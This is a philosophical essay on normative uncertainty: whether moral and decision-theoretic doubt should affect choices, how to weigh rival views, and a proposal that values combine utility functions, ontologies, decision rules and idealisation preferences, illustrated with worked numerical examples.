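# Acting under normative uncertainty when values combine utility functions, ontologies, decision rules and idealisation preferences

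## Uncertainty about which normative framework is right

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which standards of value, belief or choice are correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, and a person who knows nearly all the relevant facts can still have a lot of it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she can pay for four bed nets that will protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every morally relevant fact about what the money could do, she may not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

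Normative uncertainty is a topic in ethics and in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when one is unsure what will happen. The problem is practical, since Alice has to do something with the money long before anyone settles what people owe to strangers. Her doubts may also go beyond morality. On one proposal, a person's values have four parts: what she ranks as better, the concepts she uses to state the ranking, the rule that takes her from the ranking to a choice, and how she would want her values corrected. She can be unsure about each of them.

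### Kinds of uncertainty

Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, compares a truck driver who cannot tell whether anyone is standing in the road with a restaurant guest who is thinking of ordering steak. The driver is unsure about a fact. The guest is certain that the animal lived in good conditions and that the slaughter met current standards, but is morally uncertain because they do not know whether animals have a moral status that makes it wrong to treat them as livestock.

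Decision-theoretic uncertainty, or doubt about what makes a choice rational, is less familiar but just as ordinary. A man buying a washing machine can add a five-year warranty for £60. He accepts that repairs over five years cost £40 on average, and he could afford any of them. He has no moral worry about the purchase, but he cannot decide whether it is sensible to pay extra for certainty. Experts disagree about such questions too. Under the prevailing theory of rational choice, people should maximise expected utility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to that theory.

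People can also be uncertain about which standards of belief are right. Suppose two sisters, equally well informed and equally careful, read the same evidence about a new medicine. One concludes that it works, and the other concludes that it does not. The first sister knows exactly how each of them reasoned, but she is unsure whether the disagreement by itself requires her to be less confident.

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. A father who tells his daughter that lying is wrong may be certain that she should stop lying, yet not know whether he has stated a fact that would hold whatever anyone thought or voiced an attitude he shares with his neighbours. Such metaethical uncertainty affects how we should understand moral uncertainty, because if there are no such independent facts, no one can be ignorant of them. The essay *Moral uncertainty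 and moral realism are in tension* distinguishes metaethical uncertainty from two conditions that people easily confuse with it. In the first, a person does not know what her values would be after ideal reflection. In the second, her values are under-defined, so there is not yet an answer for her to find.

Writers do not agree on labels. The EA Forum's *Normative uncertainty* divides normative uncertainty into moral, prudential (about what is good for oneself), epistemological and decision-theoretic kinds, and notes that some authors use "moral" or "normative" for the moral and prudential kinds together. The basic distinction between factual and normative uncertainty does seem to be reflected in how people think. Theisen and Germar (2024) tested it on people's moral judgements in *Uncertain facts or uncertain values*, and Theisen reports that they found two psychological dimensions that closely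 match it.

The two sorts of doubt are distinct but not independent. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, imagines a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for the cause she judges worthiest. Someone who trusts her judgement but doesn't know her opinions will guess where she is on Saturday partly by asking which cause is worthiest. If it is relieving poverty, she is probably at the homeless shelter. A change in that person's ethical views can therefore change their prediction about where Ulrikke is.

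In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that a reasonable person should be substantially uncertain about a great many moral questions. Intelligent and well-meaning people have disagreed about ethics for centuries without converging, and they do not share a method for settling their disputes. Moral opinion also changes over time. Many societies once accepted slavery and arranged marriage, and later generations will probably find some of today's convictions just as strange. Tarsney also cites the psychological finding that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains some date or quantity, the true figure falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. Nobody can run that check on moral judgements, so applying the finding to them is an extrapolation, and the argument from disagreement seems stronger. Neither argument shows that every moral claim is uncertain enough to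 matter. Tarsney grants that one's credence in a duty to torture babies for fun may be too close to zero to be worth taking into account.

### Where the discussion began

Medieval confessors advised people using rules for acting on uncertain opinions, although probability was not yet a number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* (2014). A few philosophers returned to the problem late in the twentieth century, some while writing about abortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* dates sustained interest from Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Jacob Ross (2006) and Andrew Sepielli (2009) then defended their own versions of the idea that an agent should weigh moral views by how likely each is and how much is at stake according to each. MacAskill's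 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), developed the idea into a general theory and extended it to doubts about decision theory. The field was still small in 2020, when MacAskill and his co-authors counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated the topic at length.

### Credence, utility and choiceworthiness

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A walker with credence 0.6 in rain is somewhat more confident of rain than of a dry day. People can also have credences in moral claims, and a person's credences in a set of rival views should add up to 1 if exactly one of those views must be right. Intermediate degrees of belief may not make sense for morality, and Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts this among the three most serious worries about the whole approach. MacAskill and his co-authors use exact figures only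 for convenience and believe that all their claims would still hold with imprecise credences.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers need not measure money or pleasure, and they need not be selfish: someone who would rather give £20 away than dine on it gives the first outcome the higher utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if one takes that option:

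EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given A) × U(*o*)

Choiceworthiness is how strongly a normative view favours an option, on that view's own scale. It is a broader notion than the goodness of results. For example, a view on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences still ranks honest options as more choiceworthy than dishonest ones. Some views give only an order, with no indication of how far apart the options are. Others leave certain pairs of options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The views that are easiest to handle support judgements such as "slightly worse than the first option but far better than the third", so one can express their choiceworthiness in numbers, much as one does with utility.

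### Why the unit is arbitrary

Such numbers carry less information than they appear to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker can get wet, stay dry but carry an umbrella, or stay dry with free hands. The probability of rain is 0.6. The first and third rows below use the encyclopedia's figures. The second row triples every utility in the first and adds 7.

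| Scale | Wet | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Tripled, plus 7 | 7 | 22 | 37 | 22 | 19 |
| Same order, different gaps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

On the original scale, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. Tripling the utilities and adding 7 changes every figure, but the walker should still take the umbrella. The best option also stays the same whenever each utility U is replaced with *k*U + *c*, where *k* is a positive number and *c* is any number. Because the probabilities of an option's outcomes add up to 1, its expected utility changes from EU to *k*EU + *c*. This change is the same for every option, so their ranking doesn't change.

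The third row shows that some rescalings change the decision. It keeps the three outcomes in the same order, yet the walker should now leave the umbrella behind, because the relative sizes of the gaps have changed. On the first two scales, the step from wet to dry with an umbrella is as large as the step from there to dry with free hands. On the third scale, the second step is twice the first. These ratios between gaps are what a utility function records. *Utility function*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example in which the entire content of the function is that the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

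The zero and the unit are therefore free choices, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Calling an outcome "worth 10" means nothing until someone has fixed both. MacAskill and his co-authors give the same condition for choiceworthiness. If a set of numbers represents a view, then multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives another set that represents it.

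### The diner and the shrimp

MacAskill's thesis describes a case in which Jane chooses between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. One of the views she takes seriously favours the risotto for the sake of animals, and none favours the foie gras, so she can order the risotto without comparing how much is at stake under each view.

Now take a diner who likes shrimp better than the vegetable dish. She has credence 0.1 in a view on which shrimp matter a great deal, so that eating them costs 100 units. She has credence 0.9 in a view on which they barely matter and eating them gains 1 unit, for the pleasure of the meal. Let the vegetable dish count as zero on both views. If she treats her moral doubt as the walker treats the weather, she works out

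0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1

and orders the vegetables. She does so although she is 90% confident that the shrimp would have been the better choice. Her confidence would have to rise a long way to change the result: with these stakes, shrimp come out ahead only if her credence that they matter a great deal is below 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

The result of a sum like this one can be sensitive to the values assigned. Theisen considers a gynaecologist who is 70% certain that a fetus has no moral status. Performing an abortion scores −100 if the fetus does have moral status, refusing one scores −40 if it does not, and the other two combinations score zero. Performing then has an expected value of −30 and refusing has −28, so refusing is the better option. If the −40 were −50, performing would be better. Theisen calls the assignment of these values arbitrary and uses them only to illustrate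 the method.

Better estimates alone would not solve the diner's problem, because her calculation depends on a conversion rate between the scales of her two views, and neither view's own ranking of options supplies one. In the umbrella case, a single utility function covers both rain and sunshine, so changing the unit changes it for every outcome at once. The diner's two views each have their own scale. Suppose we rewrite the first view in a unit twenty times larger, so that eating shrimp has a value of −5 instead of −100. Taken alone, that view still gives the same advice in every possible choice. But the diner's sum is now 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, so she should order the shrimp. The two dishes tie when the first view gives eating shrimp a value of −9.

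The question is whether a view that the diner thinks is probably false should decide her dinner because so much more is at stake on it. On the original figures, it should if the right rule is the one behind her sum, maximising expected choiceworthiness, and if a unit on one view equals a unit on the other. But Podgorski names Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among the philosophers who argue that only uncertainty about facts bears on what a person ought to do. If they are right, the diner's 10% has no place in the calculation.

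## Whether normative uncertainty should change what one does

The dispute over the diner's 10% is about the subjective "ought", which depends on what a person has reason to believe, whereas the objective "ought" depends on all the facts. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that she has every reason to think is a cure, and it kills him. Objectively, she ought not to have given it, but subjectively, she did what she ought. Both sides agree that uncertainty about facts bears on the subjective "ought", but they disagree about whether normative uncertainty does too. In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, Robinson calls those who think it does "Includers" and those who think it doesn't "Excluders". Sepielli, MacAskill and Tarsney are Includers, while Harman, Weatherson and Hedden are Excluders.

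### The case for counting it

The main argument for the Includers is an analogy with factual risk. In Frank Jackson's example, a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs. She knows that one of the first two would cure her patient completely and the other would kill him, but not which is which. The third would leave him with minor symptoms. She should prescribe the third, although she is certain it is not the best of the three.

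In Tarsney's moral counterpart, a newly elected dictator for life has credence 0.5 in a view on which only happiness matters and 0.5 in a view on which only human excellence does. Her advisers offer three plans. Citizens would average 100 units of excellence and no happiness in a Spartan society, 100 units of happiness and no excellence inside pleasure machines, and 95 units of each in a free society. She is certain that one of the two extreme plans is best, yet the free society seems the sensible choice. It has the highest expected choiceworthiness as long as a unit of excellence is worth between a nineteenth of a unit and nineteen units of happiness, so this result doesn't require an exact conversion rate between the two views. Tarsney admits that readers may favour the free society for its own sake, whatever they think about uncertainty, which weakens the example.

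Tarsney's other argument starts from the enkratic conception of rationality, which he defends. On this view, acting rationally means making choices that cohere with one's beliefs about what one has reason to do. In his example, Simon believes that it would be best to fast and repent in the desert, but endless parties in the city would satisfy more of his desires. If Simon chooses the parties, he can't justify the choice even to himself, so Tarsney concludes that fasting is more rational for him.

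Simon's case shows at most that full moral beliefs matter. An example from Ralph Wedgwood helps extend the argument to partial beliefs. A woman is 99.9% confident that an action will save one life and do nothing else of importance, but there is a 0.1% risk that it will kill a million people. She is very confident that the action is the best one available, but she still shouldn't take it, because in expectation it saves about one life and kills a thousand people. Her uncertainty is factual, but if coherence requires her to respond to a small chance of doing something terrible, it is hard to see why it should matter whether that chance comes from factual or moral uncertainty.

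Excluders don't have to approve of people who act against their convictions. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, suggests that someone with a true moral belief ought to act on it, while someone with a false one ought to give it up. But people can't tell from the inside which of their moral beliefs are false. Tarsney argues that an Excluder who is unsure about morality must either act on the view she finds most likely, in which case her moral beliefs are guiding her after all, or admit that she has no rational way to choose. Hedden replies that such a person often has ordinary reasons to keep thinking, and that if time runs out she may simply have to decide.

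### Moral ignorance and blame

If you give a friend rat poison, justifiably believing it is a painkiller, you are not to blame for his death. Elizabeth Harman argues that moral ignorance is different. In one of her examples, Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect its finances, but we still blame him. Harman reasons that if false moral beliefs changed what a person ought to do, they would excuse him. Since they don't excuse him, they don't change what he ought to do.

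Tarsney rejects both steps. Whether someone deserves blame may not depend on whether he acted rationally. For a strict utilitarian, it depends on whether blaming him does any good, so a rational person could deserve blame. Max is also a misleading example, because we can hardly imagine that his belief is justified. Tarsney prefers a case from Samuel Kerstein about a colonel who expects to be captured and tortured until she reveals where several persecuted families are hiding. After careful thought, she concludes that morality permits her to take her own life to protect them, and she does. If her reasoning contained a subtle mistake, that would surely lessen any blame.

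Hedden points out that even if moral ignorance excuses people, it does not follow that the Includers are right. An abusive childhood can make a violent man less blameworthy, but there is no sense of "ought" in which he ought to have been violent. It seems that people can be blameless for doing what they subjectively ought not to do, and blameworthy for doing what they subjectively ought to do, so I don't expect facts about blame to settle the dispute.

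Hedden offers a deeper reason for treating moral and factual ignorance differently. If we can know basic moral truths by reflection alone, then they are in principle available to everyone, whereas no one can learn what is in a pill bottle just by reflecting. But the answers to long calculations are also available by reflection, and an engineer who has worked out the load on a bridge by hand should still allow for the chance that she made a mistake.

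### Caring about rightness as such

Bernard Williams described a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. If he stops to check that morality permits him to favour his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Michael Smith argued more generally that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and that caring only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is a fetish. Weatherson applies this to moral uncertainty, arguing that a woman who gives up meat merely because eating it might be wrong seems to care about wrongness when she should care about animals. Hedden accepts that a good person may want to think further about morality, but thinks hedging between moral views is still fetishistic.

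Sepielli replies that a person can hedge out of concern for the cow. She may care about its suffering, or about treating it with respect, while being unsure how much either matters. Jamie Dreier's suggestion also helps, that a good person may want to become someone who cares, for its own sake, about whatever is important. Some concern for rightness itself also looks admirable, as in Tarsney's example of a taxpayer who returns an accidental overpayment because it is the right thing to do. Weatherson has to hold that people who say they act for this reason are mistaken about their motives.

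Excluders can also appeal to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is wrong. We admire Huck for ignoring his moral beliefs. Tarsney answers by changing the story so that Huck's mistake is factual. This Huck is a utilitarian whose teachers have convinced him that slavery increases total happiness. He too helps Jim out of friendship, and we admire him just as much. Nobody concludes from this that factual beliefs are irrelevant to what a person ought to do, so the original story can't show that moral beliefs are irrelevant.

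In Weatherson's other, non-moral example, Bob has a little credence in the view that appreciating beauty makes a life go better, even for someone who isn't moved by art. He could visit a gallery without giving anything up, but doesn't bother, and Weatherson sees nothing irrational in that. Tarsney doesn't share the intuition, and suspects that the example persuades people mainly because the view about beauty is so implausible. Hedging seems much more reasonable when one is unsure whether to aim for pleasant moments or for a life that one will look back on with satisfaction.

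### Whether any coherent rule exists

Hedden's objection to the rules themselves is harder to answer. He argues that the rule behind the diner's sum can't be made general because, even apart from the difficulty of comparing stakes, some moral views don't fit the arithmetic it requires.

On some moral views, giving $1,000 to charity is admirable but optional. If such a view assigns giving a higher value than saving the money, a rule that maximises expected value makes giving compulsory. If it assigns them the same value, even a tiny credence in a mild egoism on which saving is slightly better makes the rule require saving. Absolutist views raise a different problem. If no chance of rescuing someone can justify any risk of murder, no finite value is low enough for murder, but an infinitely low one makes the absolutist view outweigh every other.

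These problems are serious for a universal formula, but they don't show that moral uncertainty never matters, because some choices need no formula. Jane can order the risotto instead of the foie gras without assigning any numbers. Tarsney proposes starting with groups of similar theories whose stakes we can compare, and extending the method from there. Absolutism also has trouble handling purely factual risk, since almost anything we do carries some chance of killing someone, yet excluders don't conclude that factual risk is irrelevant.

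### When factual beliefs depend on moral ones

Podgorski argues that the Excluders have a problem of their own when a person's moral beliefs affect her factual ones, as they do when someone guesses where Ulrikke volunteers. His main example is about Heloise, who has credence 0.5 in each of two theories of value. An angel brings her a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows that the angel is honest and that it understands perfectly what is good. She can tell from a squeal inside that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip.

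On Theory A, releasing an azzip has a value of 1 and releasing a buzzip −2. On Theory B, these values are reversed. Leaving the box shut has a value of 0 on both. So if Theory A is true, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, a buzzip. Either way the result is good, so Heloise should open the box. In a second case, an equally honest and well-informed devil brings a box and promises something very bad, so she should leave it shut.

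Suppose that Theory A is in fact true. An Excluder who maximises expected value takes Heloise's credences about the contents, which are 0.5 for each creature, and applies the values of the true theory:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5

She should therefore leave the angel's box shut. The calculation for the devil's box is the same. A different attitude to risk wouldn't help, because any rule based only on her credences about the creatures must treat the two boxes alike, and so must give the wrong answer for one of them.

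The usual Includer sum also fails. It gives −0.5 on each theory, so the average is also −0.5. Includers can fix this by calculating an option's value on each theory using Heloise's credences conditional on that theory being true. The angel's box then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the devil's scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2.

Podgorski thinks that Excluders can't make this repair because the repair uses Heloise's credences in the two theories. Their closest alternative is to assume only the theory that is actually true. That gives the right answers for both boxes, but fails elsewhere. In one example, utilitarianism is true, but Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable. His friend Tom, a utilitarian, wants to steal a book that they both think contains the moral truth. Tom will be pleased if the book supports him, and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. Huck expects a rampage.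 But if utilitarianism is true, the book will please Tom, so the revised rule implies that Huck ought to help steal it, even though nothing Huck believes or cares about would make sense of helping. Excluders could instead hold that it is never rational to be unsure which moral theory is true, but this is hard to believe about a subject as difficult as ethics.

Robinson has a simpler reply. Heloise is certain that the angel is honest and has promised something good, so an Excluder can ignore the creatures and give the angel's box a value of 1 and the devil's −2. This seems right for Heloise, but only because the message settles how good the outcome will be. Robinson therefore gives the Excluders a harder case. You have an urgent message for a friend like Ulrikke, who is probably at the homeless shelter if one moral theory is true and helping her new neighbours if another is. You can reach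 only one place in time. Where you ought to go depends on where you think she is, and that depends on your credences in the two moral theories.

Robinson thinks Excluders can escape even this if they adopt a particular account of relevance and stop defining normative uncertainty as uncertainty about normative facts. Their position would then be consistent, but no longer the simple claim that only uncertainty about non-normative facts matters.

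### Uncertainty about the rule itself

Includers face a regress. Suppose the diner agrees that she should weigh her two views but isn't sure which metanormative rule to use. If her uncertainty about morality matters, her uncertainty about the rule should matter too, so she needs a further rule for choosing between rules. She can be unsure about that rule as well, and so on.

In some cases the regress settles by itself. For example, a person might face an option with an even chance of being worth 12 or 0. She has credence 0.5 in an averaging rule, which values an option at its expected value, and 0.5 in a cautious rule, which values it halfway between its expected value and its worst possible value. At the first level, these rules value the option at 6 and 3. She then treats 6 and 3 as equally likely values and applies both rules again.

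| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.125 | 3.9375 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both columns approach 4, the fixed point. If the alternative is worth 5 for certain, the rules disagree at the first level but both favour the alternative from the second level on. If the alternative is worth exactly 4, the rules disagree at every finite level, but the limit shows that the two options are equally good.

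Convergence of this kind is certain only under fairly strict conditions. The person must give credence to a finite number of rules, and each rule must assign a value in every case, on a common scale. Small changes in the values a rule takes as inputs must produce only small changes in its output. The same rule must be correct at every level. Finally, when a rule's inputs differ, its output must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest of them. One can drop the conditions about small changes and about the same rule being correct at every level, but only by continuing the hierarchy beyond every finite level.

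The demand for compromise is the most troubling, because some familiar rules violate it. Suppose an option has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, and the chooser has credence 0.99 in averaging and 0.01 in a rule that values every option at its worst possible result. Averaging values the option at 0.99 on the first level, 0.99² on the second, 0.99³ on the third, and eventually at almost nothing, so she would end up preferring a guaranteed 0.0001. If she gives some credence to both a worst-case rule and a best-case rule, the range of values never narrows.

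Tarsney would stop the regress at the second level. He thinks the requirement to act in line with one's beliefs about reasons applies to everyone, including people who doubt it, because meeting it is part of what being rational means. Weatherson argues that if some standard must apply whatever people believe, it might as well be morality. Tarsney answers that a person can doubt a moral principle, such as that she should maximise pleasure, without being any less rational.

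This is a reasonable place to stop, but Tarsney doesn't settle exactly what the requirement is. It might be to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which would give definite advice in many cases but make every cautious person irrational by definition. Or it might be a weaker rule that forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. Hardly anyone would object to that rule, but it leaves several options open in most choices.

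## The case for treating values as bundles of four parts

Anyone who weighs rival normative views has to decide what counts as one view. Most writers on moral uncertainty take a view to be a moral theory. But two people can accept the same moral theory and still choose differently, because they use different concepts to describe the world, treat risk differently, or trust different ways of revising their opinions. On the four-part proposal, a person weighs whole bundles:

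V = (U, O, D, I)

U is a utility function, O is the ontology that supplies its concepts, D is a decision rule, and I is a set of idealisation preferences. Beliefs about ordinary facts are not part of the bundle. To make a choice, a person describes the possible outcomes in the concepts of O, uses U to give each one a number, and applies D to those numbers and her probabilities. Her idealisation preferences determine whether she acts on the result or corrects U, O or D first.

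The four-part form is a way of collecting ideas that writers have mostly discussed separately, and it shouldn't be taken for anyone's established doctrine.

### One choice and four bundles

Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes. Option S is certain to help 100 beings. Option R has a 1% chance of helping 20,000 beings and otherwise helps nobody. The beings in R live in joined groups of ten, and it isn't obvious whether such a group is ten subjects or one. Everyone who gets help benefits equally.

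| Bundle | What the donor counts | Weight on a chance *p* | Values she acts on | Value of R | Value of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beings | *p* | Her present ones | 200 | 100 |
| B | Beings | *p*² | Her present ones | 2 | 100 |
| C | Each joined group as one subject | *p* | Her present ones | 20 | 100 |
| D | Beings | *p*² | Those she would have on reflection | 160.4 | 100 |

A donor with bundle A maximises the expected number of beings she helps, so she values R at 0.01 × 20,000 = 200. She chooses it over S, which is worth 100 on every bundle because its benefits are certain and the beings it helps live separately. Bundle B has a different decision rule, which makes R worth only 0.01² × 20,000 = 2. Bundle C has the same rule as bundle A but a different ontology, on which R might help 2,000 subjects and is worth 0.01 × 2,000 = 20.

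The donors with bundles B and C both choose S, but for different reasons. If the chance of success in R rose to 6%, R would be worth 72 under bundle B and 120 under bundle C, and only the donor with bundle C would switch to R.

Bundle D adds to bundle B the donor's wish to follow the values she would hold after careful reflection. She thinks it 80% likely that reflection would lead her to drop the risk weighting, so she values R at 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 2 = 160.4. She chooses R, although S is fifty times as valuable as R under her present decision rule.

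That sum is a plain average over the values she might end up with. If she also squared the 80%, she would value R at its minimum of 2 plus 0.64 × 198, or about 129, and would still choose it. The method matters more when she is less sure. To choose R, she needs a credence of just under 50% that she would drop the risk weighting if she uses a plain average, and about 70% if she squares.

### Why each part is there

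A utility function needs a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. *Values*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, points out that an agent has to state its values in terms of its own model of the world. Any such model leaves out most of the detail, and two agents in the same world will usually have different models.

In *Separability*, a chapter of his lecture notes, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent who ultimately cares about only two things, being rich and being famous. For her, the possible worlds fall into four sets: those where she is both, only rich, only famous, or neither. All the worlds in a set are equally desirable to her, whatever else happens in them. With *n* such propositions there are up to 2ⁿ sets, and a function that gives each set a number represents her basic goals. Someone has to choose the propositions before defining the function.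 A donor with bundle C would choose propositions about groups, while a donor with bundle A would choose propositions about single beings. If a person later abandons the concepts she started with, she has to translate the function, a problem that Peter de Blanc studies in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

The decision rule is a separate part because a ranking of outcomes doesn't fix a choice. In an example from *Values*, going left keeps things as they are, while going right leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. The agent can rank these three outcomes and still not know whether to go right. Utilities and probabilities help but aren't enough either, since donors with bundles A and B agree on all of them and still disagree about R. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a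 minimal account of rationality because it leaves aside whether a person's desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable, but the rule is still demanding enough to exclude bundle B.

The bundle includes idealisation preferences because people have opinions about how their own values should change. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't realise that it is a robot without feelings. Alfred only needs to learn the facts. Another example is Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. She may already know everything about the co-worker. Someone acting on her behalf has to know whether to serve that desire or her wish not to have it.

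Harriet doesn't mean to trade her wish off against the pleasure of seeing her co-worker fail, as she would if it were one more entry in her utility function. Idealisation preferences can also apply to things other than desires, as in bundle D, where the donor expects to revise her treatment of risk. But Carlsmith asks why a desire about other desires should have any special authority over them, given that it is just a desire too. This makes idealisation preferences the most disputable of the four parts.

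### The nearest published statements

In 2013 Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, posted an *Outline of Possible Sources of Values* on the forum LessWrong. Dai asks how to represent a person's values and, if the answer is a utility function, "for what decision theory and ontology?" Dai also asks whose judgement should apply and at what time, listing current intuitions and eventual judgements among the options. All four parts appear within a few lines of each other, but as open problems rather than a theory.

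Dai has also described what can go wrong when people replace their decision rule. People usually decide by a mixture of habit, moral rules, rough guesses about consequences and imitation of a role such as "environmentalist". Suppose a woman has always protected a local wetland because that is what an environmentalist does, and has never asked how good it is that the wetland exists. If she starts maximising expected utility using only the outcomes she has consciously ranked, her decisions will no longer take the wetland into account. Dai doubts we can safely assume that the part of a person that reasons about consequences already contains all their real values. This is a good reason to include the decision rule in a description of what someone values. It also suggests that the parts are harder to separate in real people than in the four donors.

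*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) comes closest to a definition. In it, a normative view combines a moral theory, epistemic principles (standards for forming beliefs) and a decision theory. Together, these are the standards someone uses to compare actions, given the information she has.

DiGiovanni's example shows how much the decision theory can matter. Kicking a puppy might shock an onlooker into working harder at a job in AI safety, which could make human extinction slightly more or less likely. A person who counts everyone's welfare equally might have a wide range of probabilities for such remote effects. If she prefers an action only when it does better under every probability in the range, she can't conclude that kicking the puppy is worse than leaving it alone. With the same moral theory and beliefs, she could instead use a decision theory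 that sets aside effects she has no clue about. If only the effect on the puppy remains, she shouldn't kick it.

His list omits ontology and idealisation preferences, but the four-part list omits epistemic principles, which can also affect a choice. Suppose the donor with bundle A can say only that R's chance of success is between 0.1% and 5%. Its expected value is then between 20 and 1,000, and if she requires an option to do better across the whole range, she can't rank it against S. Another donor with the same evidence may think she should always settle on a single probability, which lets her compare the two. The donors disagree about a standard of belief, which none of U, O, D or I covers, so a fuller bundle would have a fifth part for epistemic principles.

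All these lists depart from the more familiar division into beliefs and values. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* observes that these correspond roughly to the probabilities and utilities of expected utility theory, and that people think beliefs can be right or wrong to a greater degree than values can. For example, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity wants, the AI would correct people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. The four-part proposal counts a person's concepts and decision rule among the things that deserve respect, and critics can object to including either one.

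### Whether ontology is a matter of fact

A religious person may value God above everything. *Which values are stable under ontology* argues that if she finds out God doesn't exist, only her beliefs have to change. She is like a child who learns there are fewer sweets than he had hoped. He likes sweets as much as before, but the world suits him less well than he thought. By the same reasoning, donors with bundles A and C have the same values and disagree only about how many subjects a joined group contains.

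This is partly right. If there is a fact about whether a group has ten separate streams of experience or one, then a donor who is unsure should treat the question like any other factual uncertainty. With credence 0.5 in each answer and no risk weighting, she would value R at 0.01 × (0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 2,000) = 110 and fund it by a small margin.

But the donors could agree about every connection between a group's members and everything each member feels, and still disagree about whether to count the group as one or ten. More evidence wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about which unit matters. A defender of the proposal can answer the objection by restricting O to the concepts a person uses to state her concern and leaving everything else to her credences. A philosopher who thinks there is always a fact about how many subjects exist will expect this restricted O to explain less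 of the disagreement, at least in the case of the joined groups.

### Whether decision theory has a correct answer

If maximising expected utility is the only correct decision rule, squaring a 1% chance is a mistake, like an error in arithmetic. This matters to a trustee who spends the donor's money while she is away. He should fund S if the risk weighting is part of what she values, but he may have reason to fund R if the weighting is a mistake she would want him to correct.

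Realists about rational choice think there are facts about what people should do, and anti-realists deny it. Ben Garfinkel, in *Realism and Rationality*, points out that if anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* supports that conclusion by listing eight things it might mean for one decision theory to be better than another. These meanings give different answers in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. If a miracle overrode your nature at the moment of choice, so that the prediction no longer matched what you do, you would do better by taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. But people who actually take one box end up richer than people who actually take two, as evidential decision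 theory would lead you to expect. The essay argues that there is nothing left to debate once someone has said exactly which comparison she means.

Bundles A and B raise a similar difficulty without a predictor. On average over many such choices, donors who fund R help twice as many beings as donors who fund S. But in a single choice, a donor who funds S has a 99% chance of helping more beings than if she had funded R. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally that "winning" gives very little guidance about which beliefs and decisions are rational, and that people also need principles that don't rest on performance.

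One reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* replies by comparing decision theory to chemistry before anyone knew about elements and molecules. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists thought about materials in different ways, and it might have seemed that no way was best. Decision theory may also lack the right concepts. That is possible, but another reader notes that chemistry helped people make useful materials, while arguments about rational choice are often about what is rational regardless of one's goals.

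Garfinkel, who has some sympathy for realism, gives a case where the disagreement doesn't seem to be about ordinary facts or the meaning of words. A man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure exactly cancels the torture, so the lollipop makes the expected value positive. One theorist says he should accept for that reason. A risk-averse theorist says he shouldn't, because he is almost certain to suffer for nothing. They agree about every outcome and probability, and each understands the other. Realists can say that at most one of them is right about what the man should do.

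Anti-realism also gives the four-part proposal less support than it appears to. If there are no facts about what anyone should do, it doesn't follow that people should do what they want, so it doesn't follow that the trustee should respect the donor's attitude to risk.

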